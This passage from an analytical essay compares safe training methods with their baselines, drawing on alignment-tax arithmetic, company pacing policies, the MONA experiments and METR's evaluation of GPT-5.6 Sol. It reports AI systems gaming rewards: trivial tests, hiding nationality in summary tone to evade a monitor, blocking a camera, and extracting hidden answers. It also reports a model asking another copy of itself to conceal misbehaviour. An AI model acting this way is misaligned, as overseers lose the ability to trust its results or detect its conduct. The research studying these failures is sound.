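In Leike's example, from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the tax *t* is 1,000 per cent, or 10, but it applies only to *c*, which is 1 per cent of the model's development cost. The alignment work therefore costs 1 per cent × (1 + 10), or 11 per cent of the development cost.

With a hundredfold tax, the same work would cost 101 per cent of the cost of developing the model. A developer might still pay that to avoid a catastrophe. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the work cost 10 per cent before tax, even the 1,000 per cent tax would bring it to 110 per cent.

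A company selling access to a model incurs the tax on every answer it sells, so Leike thinks even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a market, especially since developers who use a model through a software interface (API) can easily switch to a competitor. An AI system doing alignment research has no customers to lose, and Leike would share its results freely because everyone benefits if AI is better aligned.

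Leike's 11 per cent figure assumes that each generation of AI needs a similar amount of alignment work and that the tax does not rise much. Each generation's aligned models do the alignment work for the next, so if each new generation is harder to align without losing performance, its models will be less efficient researchers and the taxes will compound. He gives no figures for this, but the table shows what would happen if the tax tripled with each generation and the untaxed work stayed at 1 per cent.

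| Generation | Cost of alignment work if the tax stays at 1,000% | Cost if the tax triples each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 11% |
| Second | 11% | 31% |
| Third | 11% | 91% |
| Fourth | 11% | 271% |

Compounding would not matter if researchers could find one solution that works for AI of any capability, because they would pay for it only once. Leike's test is then whether humanity could raise the total cost, tax included, in time. If the untaxed cost were $1 billion and the tax 1,000 per cent, the solution would cost $11 billion. Humanity could afford that if it could raise $50 billion, but not if it could raise only $5 billion. Unless the untaxed cost is already close to the most humanity could raise, cutting the tax mostly saves money rather than changing whether the solution is affordable.

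These calculations all assume that more compute can make up for whatever the safe system lacks. If the system never produces a good idea however many times it tries, or if nobody can pick the good idea out of a million bad ones, more compute won't help. A safe system can meet a fixed bar even if it needs a lot of compute, but only if it is able to do the job.

Needing more compute can also mean needing more time. On the same chips, work that needs eleven times the compute would take eleven times as long. A team with eleven times as many chips might finish as quickly as it would have without the tax, provided the work can be split into parts that run in parallel. Leike therefore still wants the delay to be short. If alignment research cannot keep up with capabilities, he says, people will have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very hard to coordinate.

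### The rival's AI researcher

Another commenter on Shlegeris's post was not reassured by the fixed bar. If safe AI can speed up alignment research, the commenter argued, unsafe AI can speed up capabilities research. The commenter thought capabilities research was easier, because it only requires reducing a model's error for a given amount of computing and doesn't require understanding human values.

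The first commenter replied that the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe AI arrives first. If equally advanced unsafe AI arrives first, things may go badly whatever baseline researchers use. But if the safe system has a long enough lead, it can improve itself and build defences before the unsafe one arrives.

A simple model shows how this affects the bar. Suppose the remaining alignment work would take human researchers W years, and the safe system works *r* times as fast as they do. It has a lead of *d* years before a rival gets an AI capabilities researcher. The rival then has C years of human work left before it reaches a dangerous system, and its AI does that work *s* times as fast. If we ignore what the rival's human researchers achieve during the lead, the safe system finishes in time if

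**W/r ≤ d + C/s**

The right-hand side is the time available, so the slowest safe system that can do the job has a speed of W divided by that time. The table uses 30 years for W and 10 for C.

| Rival's speed-up from AI | Safe system's lead | Time available | Speed the safe system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 6 years | 5 times human speed |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 15 times human speed |
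| 10 times | 2 years | 3 years | 10 times human speed |

The bar depends on rivals, but not on their test scores. A rival's large lead in coding affects the bar only if it brings the dangerous system closer. In this example, the bar triples when the rival's AI gets faster, and an extra year of lead lowers it by a third. The safe system always has at least the *d* years of its lead, however fast the rival becomes.

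The same model explains the first commenter's other point, about how much humans should do before the safe system arrives. A year of advance human work saves the system 1/*r* years. That is about five weeks if the system works at ten times human speed, but six months if it works at only twice human speed, which could decide the outcome when the lead is short. *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a reply to Leike's 2022 plan, gives another reason to start early, which is that handing alignment over to AI can fail in many ways. The reply treats getting good research out of early AI systems and doing the research oneself as comparably important.

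Leike himself raised a related worry, that a small change to his automated alignment researcher might produce a system that speeds up AI progress more than alignment. Much of the daily work in empirical alignment research resembles other machine learning research, so a system that does one well could probably do the other. He answered that machine learning research was very likely to become automated anyway, so his project would not affect the overall pace. That is a fair defence against the charge that his project would speed up AI progress, but it gives no reason to think alignment research will outpace it.

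Carlsmith points out that capabilities researchers will also have trouble checking the work of AI systems, which could slow them down. But they can often rely on a number that goes up or down, while some alignment research has no comparable measure. He considers running out of time a very serious risk even with a safe automated researcher, so he thinks restraint in developing capabilities remains extremely important. In the model, restraint lowers the bar by giving researchers more time.

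One developer's restraint may add little time, because the fastest developer determines when the dangerous system arrives. Suppose one company would build it in 24 months and another in 25. If the first pauses for six months, the system arrives only one month later, and the first company loses its lead. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about whether companies will wait under those conditions.

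### Anthropic makes waiting conditional on its rivals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set something like a fixed bar for safety. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

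Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

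The new commitments concern highly capable models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. They cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as long as necessary to get one, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
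- If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

The policy is good evidence that a company with a strong interest in safety expects competition to limit how long it can wait, but it doesn't show that competition always lowers standards. In the second situation, careful rivals would force Anthropic to be more careful.

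The policy also sets out what Anthropic promises, which may differ from what it does. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, says the company could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers made none. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. The July version, 3.4, still had an appendix on Anthropic's commitments related to competitors.

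### OpenAI holds back a more capable model

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so the persistence that made it useful may have caused some of the problem.

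*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had a more capable system and did not release it, which is evidence against a simple version of Christiano's argument from competitive pressure, in which developers always choose the more capable system.

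But the decision may have cost OpenAI little. Customers would have noticed many of these faults, so it had a commercial reason to fix them first. A model that was dangerous in ways customers could not notice would be a much harder test. OpenAI could also keep selling the original GPT-6 Astra and release other new models. In October it launched a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Terra, even though Terra was in the higher of OpenAI's two risk categories for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra.

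OpenAI also soon filled the gap at the top of its range. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling 6.1 and at most seven weeks later than originally planned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch as part of a heated battle with Anthropic, which was days away from listing its shares. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems, now without internet access, after a pause that followed a separate security incident.

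### Anthropic delays anyway

Two weeks later Anthropic announced a delay of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out principles for AI legislation and steps the company was taking voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

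Anthropic did this during a close contest with OpenAI, accepting a delay of at least six weeks, so the February policy is a poor guide to the least it will do. But the alignment work in the example above would take years, and nothing either company did in 2026 shows that it would wait that long while others continued. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the record mixed.

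Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, a measure directly relevant to how fast AI can improve AI. Earlier in November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That sounds close to Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model, though METR may have measured something different.

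Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic adopted. Anthropic may want to start with a short wait, and Amodei said the company might lengthen it. But the difference also fits the idea that a developer acting alone can wait only briefly before it loses too much ground to others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a policy framework for the pace of AI development. If rules made every developer wait, none would lose ground to the others, and a slower or more heavily taxed alignment researcher might have enough time to finish its work.

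## When the unsafe method's score is misleading

To use any of these baselines, a developer has to know how capable each system really is. The observed reward may be a poor measure of an unsafe system's capability, because reward hacking can raise the reward while the work gets worse.

Let O be a system's observed reward and G its ground-truth score, both on the same scale. The difference, O − G, is inflation, the part of the observed reward that a better test does not confirm. The unsafe method's lead is then

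**lead in observed reward = lead in ground truth + difference in inflation**

The unsafe method described earlier has an observed reward of 95 and a ground-truth score of 70. If the safe method has an observed reward of 82 and a ground-truth score of 80, the unsafe method leads by 13 points in observed reward but trails by 10 in ground truth, because its observed reward is inflated by 25 points, 23 more than the safe method's. A developer who sees only the observed rewards will choose the worse system.

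Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for overseers who cannot detect this inflation. But they could measure it in their experiments because they had designed the tasks and knew what good work looked like.

### How MONA differs from ordinary RL

The name stands for myopic, or short-sighted, optimization with non-myopic approval, which the overseer supplies.

At step *i* of a task, ordinary RL favours the action that maximises

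**rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …**

where each *r* is the reward expected at that step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action that maximises

**rᵢ + Aᵢ**

where A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer scores how useful the action seems, without looking at what it led to.
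3. The training procedure makes the action more or less likely on the basis of that score and any immediate reward.
4. The agent carries on, but nothing it earns later affects the score of the earlier action.

A developer can implement this by cutting each recorded episode into single steps before the usual RL update.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to get the undeserved reward. Suppose an agent can spend its first step either disabling a check, which the overseer scores at 0.2, or preparing honestly, which the overseer scores at 0.6. On the next step the agent earns 1 if the check is off and 0.5 if it is on. With γ = 1, ordinary RL favours the hack because its total is 1.2, compared with 1.1 for honest work. MONA favours honest preparation because it compares only the first-step scores. The overseer only has to consider disabling the check less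 useful than preparing honestly, even if it doesn't realise that disabling the check is part of a hack.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these are easier to detect and usually less dangerous, because one step gives the agent less opportunity to interfere with the overseer's judgment. MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model will never carry out a multi-step hack. It removes the incentive RL would have provided, but a model could still have picked up the goal or habit elsewhere.

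### Easy tests and bad code

Two of the three experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gave MONA and ordinary RL the same rewards. The only difference was whether rewards from the second step could influence training on the first.

In the programming experiment, the model first read a problem description and wrote ten tests. An untrained copy of the model rated each test, giving one point if the test was valid and correct, and 0.3 if it was only one of these. It was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program, and its reward for the program was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed. This reward had ten times the weight of the reward from the test ratings.

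David Lindner, of the MONA team, gave Filan an example of how a model can exploit these rewards. If the task is to count something in a list, the model can write tests that use only the empty list, for which the answer is zero, and then write a program that always returns zero. The program passes all of the model's tests but would fail almost any better test.

Ordinary RL learned to write trivial tests. Over ten runs, its average observed reward was higher than MONA's, but its ground-truth score was lower. MONA's model also tried easy tests during training but did not learn to rely on them.

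Filan questioned why MONA produced good tests at all. If the rater only checks correctness, easy tests should earn as much reward as thorough ones, and they are shorter. Lindner replied that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the rater a reasonable stand-in for a person, who would find ten near-identical tests odd even without suspecting a hack. So MONA probably succeeded here both because it removed the pressure to write easy tests and because the rater added some pressure to write better ones.

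The model also found a single-step hack, writing a program that listed each test case and its expected answer. For both methods, the researchers discouraged this by deducting 0.002 points per character, so that long lists of special cases no longer gained points overall. Without this penalty, the comparison would have been less informative about multi-step hacking, which is the problem MONA is supposed to solve.

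### A forbidden shortcut in loan decisions

The loan experiment raises a different problem. The unsafe system's decisions do match the outcomes it is meant to predict, but the system breaks a rule about how to make those decisions.

The researchers generated applications with details such as age, income and expenses. They marked each applicant for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, reversed the decision for a random 30 per cent, and then assigned a nationality that always matched the final decision. Whether income exceeded expenses therefore predicted the right answer for 70 per cent of applicants, while nationality, which the model was not supposed to use, predicted it for all of them.

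In the first step it summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality or hint about it. In the second step it saw only the summary and decided whether to accept the applicant. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The best average reward without nationality is

**0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4**

With nationality it is 1.

Ordinary RL scored close to 1 while almost never triggering the monitor. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but described an English applicant with identical finances as having an extremely low margin after expenses.

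To confirm that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed it on each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer they counted as correct. The score of an agent that relied only on nationality would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed. MONA had reached roughly 0.4 without using nationality.

The gap of about 0.6 between MONA and a perfect unconstrained policy comes almost entirely from obeying the rule, since no method that obeys it could score above 0.4. A lender that ignored the rule could build the higher-scoring system, so the unconstrained baseline is achievable here. If its competitors ignore the rule, a lender that uses MONA will be at a real disadvantage. Enforcing the rule against those competitors would fix this, but changing the training method would not.

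### A camera and two boxes

The third experiment used a simple grid, which let the researchers study longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole, and is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole to collect the reward twice.

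The observed reward gives 1 point for each box and subtracts 0.01 for each step. The intended score is the same, except that it subtracts 1 point for the second box. If the honest plan takes 10 steps to earn the reward for one box and the hack takes 30 steps to earn it for two, the observed rewards are 0.9 for the honest plan and 1.7 for the hack. Their intended scores are 0.9 and −0.3.

The researchers varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps ahead that training takes into account. The horizon is 1 in MONA and the whole episode, up to 50 steps, in ordinary RL. With perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that did the task as intended, a horizon of 1 produced the intended behaviour. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

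With poor approval and a short horizon, the agent often failed to get a box into the hole at all. Even when the approval was very noisy, though, an intermediate horizon could give good performance without hacking. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the horizon could safely be longer when the hack was harder. Outside the laboratory, a designer would not know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

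The trend doesn't always hold. Farquhar and colleagues built a small decision problem in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and an agent that considers two steps earns −91, because the path that looks best over two steps turns out badly.

MONA also worked when training started from an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned the hack and did the task properly after about as much training as an agent starting from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA works partly by changing which behavior training rewards, and not only by keeping agents from discovering the hack, since this agent already knew it.

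### How the verdict depends on the baseline

Whether MONA is competitive in these experiments depends on the comparison:

| MONA compared with | Programming | Loans | Camera, with perfect approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, on observed reward | Behind | Behind, about 0.4 against nearly 1 | Behind |
| Ordinary RL, on ground truth | Ahead | Ahead, because ordinary RL breaks the rule | Ahead |
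| Ideal policy without the constraint | Not measured | About 0.6 behind | Behind, because that policy takes both boxes |
| Ideal policy with the constraint | Not measured | Roughly level | Roughly level |
| Overseer choosing the actions itself | Probably ahead | Probably ahead | Roughly level |

MONA will nearly always score lower than ordinary RL on observed reward, because ordinary RL tries to maximise the total observed reward and MONA does not. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as close to true by definition. Lindner told Filan that the trade-off between safety and performance appeared in these environments only when he judged performance by observed reward. MONA's lower score is of little use for choosing between the methods, but it is what a developer without a better test would see.

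The last comparison came from a commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post about the work, who asked why an overseer that can judge every action shouldn't choose the actions itself. The commenter imagined three possible results for MONA. The trained agent might pick what the overseer would have picked, pick useless actions that impress the overseer, or find useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of. Only the third result justifies the extra training. To make the comparison fair, the commenter would also let the overseer see the results of its actions and undo any that went badly.

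The MONA team replied that the first point on each training curve partly answers the question. Before training, the agent is the same model as the overseer, so its score shows roughly how well the overseer would do the task itself. MONA's ground-truth score rose above that starting point in both language-model experiments. The team acknowledged that the argument is weaker for the programming task, where they had handicapped the agent but not the overseer.

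Another reason for caution is that some of the feedback came from running the program or checking the loan decision, not from the overseer's opinion. An overseer with the same feedback might have improved too, but nobody has run that comparison. In the camera experiment, perfect approval comes from a policy that already does the task correctly, so MONA had no room to improve on that policy.

### Move 37 and the cost of being predictable

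MONA may also miss good strategies. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder but turned out to be strong. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could learn such a move, because its value surprised even experts.

In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so the observed reward matches the ground truth and ordinary RL already trains under perfect supervision. The achievable and idealised baselines are therefore the same system. MONA has no inflation to avoid, so at best it can match ordinary RL.

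Suppose a familiar move in Go gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and a strange one gives 60 per cent, but the overseer estimates the strange move at 45 per cent. Moves have no immediate reward except at the end of the game, so MONA chooses entirely by the overseer's estimates. It plays the familiar move, which is 5 percentage points less likely to win.

The loss comes from the overseer's estimates, as Farquhar and colleagues prove. Let V\*(s′) be the expected future reward from the next state *s′* if the agent plays perfectly from then on. If the overseer's approval equals this value, MONA chooses the action that maximises

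**r + E[V\*(s′)]**

which is the standard condition for the best possible policy. MONA with ideal approval therefore gives up nothing. If the approval instead equals the expected future reward under some expert's policy, MONA performs at least as well as that expert, because at each step it takes the action that the expert's own forecasts rate highest. These results concern observed reward and assume perfect optimisation. Where the reward is wrong, a policy that is ideal by this standard may include the hack.

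Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. Lee did not dismiss it when he returned to the board, and the commentators seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. A strong amateur would probably have rated the move poorly, but a leading professional in 2016 might not have. Lindner suggested that a team of experts debating the move might have approved it.

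Filan thought some of the opening moves that AI discovered were harder cases. They look wrong until one plays out the next several moves and finds that the obvious replies fail. He estimated that looking ahead ten moves would often be enough, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

A developer could therefore recover some of the lost performance by training with a horizon of ten moves instead of one. That would carry little risk in Go, because a program can get a high reward only by winning. In the camera experiment, the same change could teach the agent to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA mainly where the measure of success is imperfect and overseers cannot reliably judge the agent's methods.

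### When approval is misleading too

An overseer's mistakes can also bring back multi-step hacking. The danger is greatest when the overseer bases approval on an action's outcome rather than on whether the action makes sense.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and using the result as approval for the summary. The summaries that led to the most correct decisions hinted at nationality, so the agent learned to convey nationality through the summaries' tone, which the frozen model picked up. This happened even though correct decisions may seem like a sensible measure of a summary's usefulness. At the extreme, an overseer could play out the whole task in the real world and base its approval on the final reward, which would make MONA the same as ordinary RL.

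Asking a better forecaster can cause a similar problem. Suppose the overseer sets up a prediction market on how well a loan summary will score. A trader who notices the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high score but has no reason to explain why. The overseer then approves the summary without understanding it.

Filan described this as a dangerous middle level of knowledge, where the overseer can foresee an action's good result but not the bad method that produces it. An overseer who couldn't foresee the result wouldn't reward the action for it, and one who understood exactly how the action produced it could reject the action. Lindner agreed that the problem could arise with a prediction market, but thought it would be uncommon with people who judge a plan by thinking it through. Neither had evidence on how common it would be with powerful systems.

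This limits how much more competitive a developer can make MONA by improving its forecasts. Understanding the steps better helps both safety and performance, but merely predicting the reward better can raise measured performance while undoing the safety.

### How far the results generalise

The experiments show that the ranking of two methods can reverse when researchers replace the observed reward with a better test, but not how often this happens, because the team built the environments to make multi-step hacking easy to produce and observe. Lindner says they began with more realistic tasks, but the language models of the time explored too poorly for even ordinary RL to work. One commenter asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being hackable, to see how close MONA comes to ordinary RL when there is less to gain from preventing hacks. The team agreed, but had moved on to other work.

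In the programming experiment, Gemini already solved the problems well, which left RL little to improve, so the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They think this subtly affected how it explored and learned. Some of the improvement may therefore come from overcoming this instruction, and it may be a poor guide to how much MONA would improve a model that was doing its best. The researchers also chose training settings that worked for both methods but did not tune them for the best result.

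The largest omission is a baseline of ordinary RL with its faults patched, as a competent developer would run it. Farquhar and colleagues explain why patching may eventually fail, but they do not test it. A simple patch would probably have been enough for the loan task. If the lender deleted nationality before the model saw the application, the model would have no forbidden information to encode, and ordinary RL could at best tie with MONA at 0.4. The experiment is more informative about cases where such information is harder to remove.

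Independent work has so far covered only the camera task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackaged the published code and compared ordinary RL with MONA. Ordinary RL hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval never did. Those figures come from data the original team released rather than from a second full training run.

Heath also replaced perfect approval with a learned version, as a real developer would have to. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table shows the best result.

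| Method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Learned approval scores 4.2 points higher than ordinary RL on intended behaviour but 88 points lower than perfect approval, which nobody could supply for a task they had not already solved. A developer who needed the agent to do the job would reject both learned approval and ordinary RL.

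Even the small lead over ordinary RL is weak evidence. Heath trained the learned-approval agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most of the new results come from a single run. Heath also discloses that AI agents did part of the work. An agent that usually fails to get one box into the hole has little chance to block a camera and deliver two, so the absence of hacking may only mean that it had not learned much. With longer training, it might become competent, start hacking, or both.

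### Measuring a model that cheats

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, better tests revealed the inflation. Such tests only work if the model doesn't cheat on them too. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the 50 per cent time horizon METR estimates for a model is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model can keep running. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with its ReAct agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected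 answer.

The estimate changes enormously depending on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest figure is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

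A small example shows why no scoring rule can settle the matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in five and fails in two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success and 60 per cent if we discard the five attempts. What we want to know is how often the model would have succeeded without cheating. If it could have solved a fraction *q* of the tasks on which it cheated, the answer is

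**(3 + 5q) / 10**

Counting cheating as failure assumes that *q* is 0, and counting it as success assumes that *q* is 1. Discarding the attempts assumes that *q* is 0.6, the same as the success rate on the other five. That is too high if the model tends to cheat when it is stuck, and could be too low if it cheats because cheating is quicker. To measure *q*, an evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

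This uncertainty affects any comparison that uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline. Suppose a more carefully trained model had a time horizon of 20 hours. It would be ahead of the 11.3-hour estimate but far behind the other two, and even its lead would be doubtful because the interval for the 11.3-hour estimate reaches 40 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Rather than rely on its own estimate, METR used the long-term trend and other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

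The right way to count cheating depends on whether the score is meant to estimate the model's value or its danger. Someone who needs a working program gets nothing from a model that has only discovered what the tests expect, so the usual rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for estimating value. The rule is less suitable for estimating danger, because finding exploits in a test environment is itself a capability.

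METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also make a 2025 claim by the MONA team hard to maintain. In the discussion of their post, the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, partly because there "isn't much serious reward hacking going on at all". Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating even resembles multi-step reward hacking. In one case, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, which helps only if it uses the information later. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and its findings do not show whether RL caused this behaviour or whether MONA would have prevented it.

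But the advice also assumed that people could still detect reward hacking and patch it, and METR's findings mostly support this. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also credited OpenAI with monitoring the model closely and not training against its written reasoning. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

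OpenAI also reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would find few cheating attempts by such a model, so its time horizon would look more reliable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it could be just as inflated.

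## Matching effort and setting the margin

Even if neither score is inflated, the gap between a safe method and its baseline depends on how much compute, tuning and elicitation researchers gave each. The safe method is competitive if the gap is small enough for a developer to accept.

### Paying for lost performance with compute

A safe model can often make up for lost performance with extra inference compute, the computing a model does when it answers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike counts this extra compute as the performance tax, so a model that must always generate two answers has a tax of 100 per cent.

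If the model needs *n* answers on a fraction *f* of its tasks and one answer on the rest, then

**tax = f × (n − 1)**

In Leike's other example, a model has to generate four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He calculates the tax as 4 × 10 per cent, or 40 per cent. But the model would have generated one of those answers anyway, so only three are extra and the tax is 30 per cent. Counting every answer would also make the tax in his two-answer example 200 per cent instead of 100.

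A tax in compute can rank methods differently from a tax in points. Suppose a safe model solves 60 per cent of problems at each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the developer can recognise a correct solution. With two attempts, the model solves 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent. A safe model that solves 90 per cent at each attempt would reach 99 per cent with two. Closing the 24-point gap for the first model and the 9-point gap for the second therefore carries the same compute tax of 100 per cent.

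These figures are optimistic because a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again, and because checking answers also takes compute. If a check takes half as much compute as an answer, two checked answers use three times as much as one unchecked answer, so the tax is 200 per cent.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a trade-off between compute and safety. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort.

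Researchers found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This may be because a larger model does more computation inside the network for each word it writes, so less of its thinking has to appear in the text.

OpenAI calls the cost of choosing the smaller model a monitorability tax. It describes the loss of capability as small, but does not reduce the tax to a single figure. The size of the tax also depends on what the comparison holds equal, as these invented numbers show:

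| System | Compute per answer | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 | 70 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 3 | 70 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 3 | 73 |

The small model needs 200 per cent more compute to reach equal capability, and is 3 points behind at equal compute. Both figures measure the same disadvantage, so adding them would count it twice.

The experiment has some limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. They measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, which resemble the training tasks. They also did not count the extra time users would wait for the small model to finish.

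### Tuning both methods

A comparison at equal compute is still unfair if researchers tuned one method carefully and copied the other's settings from an old paper. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in research on optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Most developers pretrain with an optimiser called AdamW, and papers proposing replacements often claimed that the new optimiser trained a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

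To test these claims, the researchers tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept changes that clearly reduced the error, and repeated the process until nothing helped. They then estimated how much data AdamW would need to match each alternative's final error:

**speedup = data AdamW needs / data the alternative used**

The same formula works for safe training. If a safe method needs 10 billion words of training data to reach an error that the baseline reaches with 8 billion, its speedup is 0.8. If both use the same compute per word, the safe method needs 25 per cent more training compute.

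No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. Much of the claimed advantage had come from a weak baseline. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3, and changing just the learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. The developers of Soap, one of the alternatives, had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen, Hall and colleagues measured.

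Giving every method the same settings does not make a comparison fair, because each works best with different ones. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.1 for the optimiser AdamW but about 0.6 for another, Lion. Comparing methods partway through training can also mislead, since some optimisers improve quickly at first and then level off.

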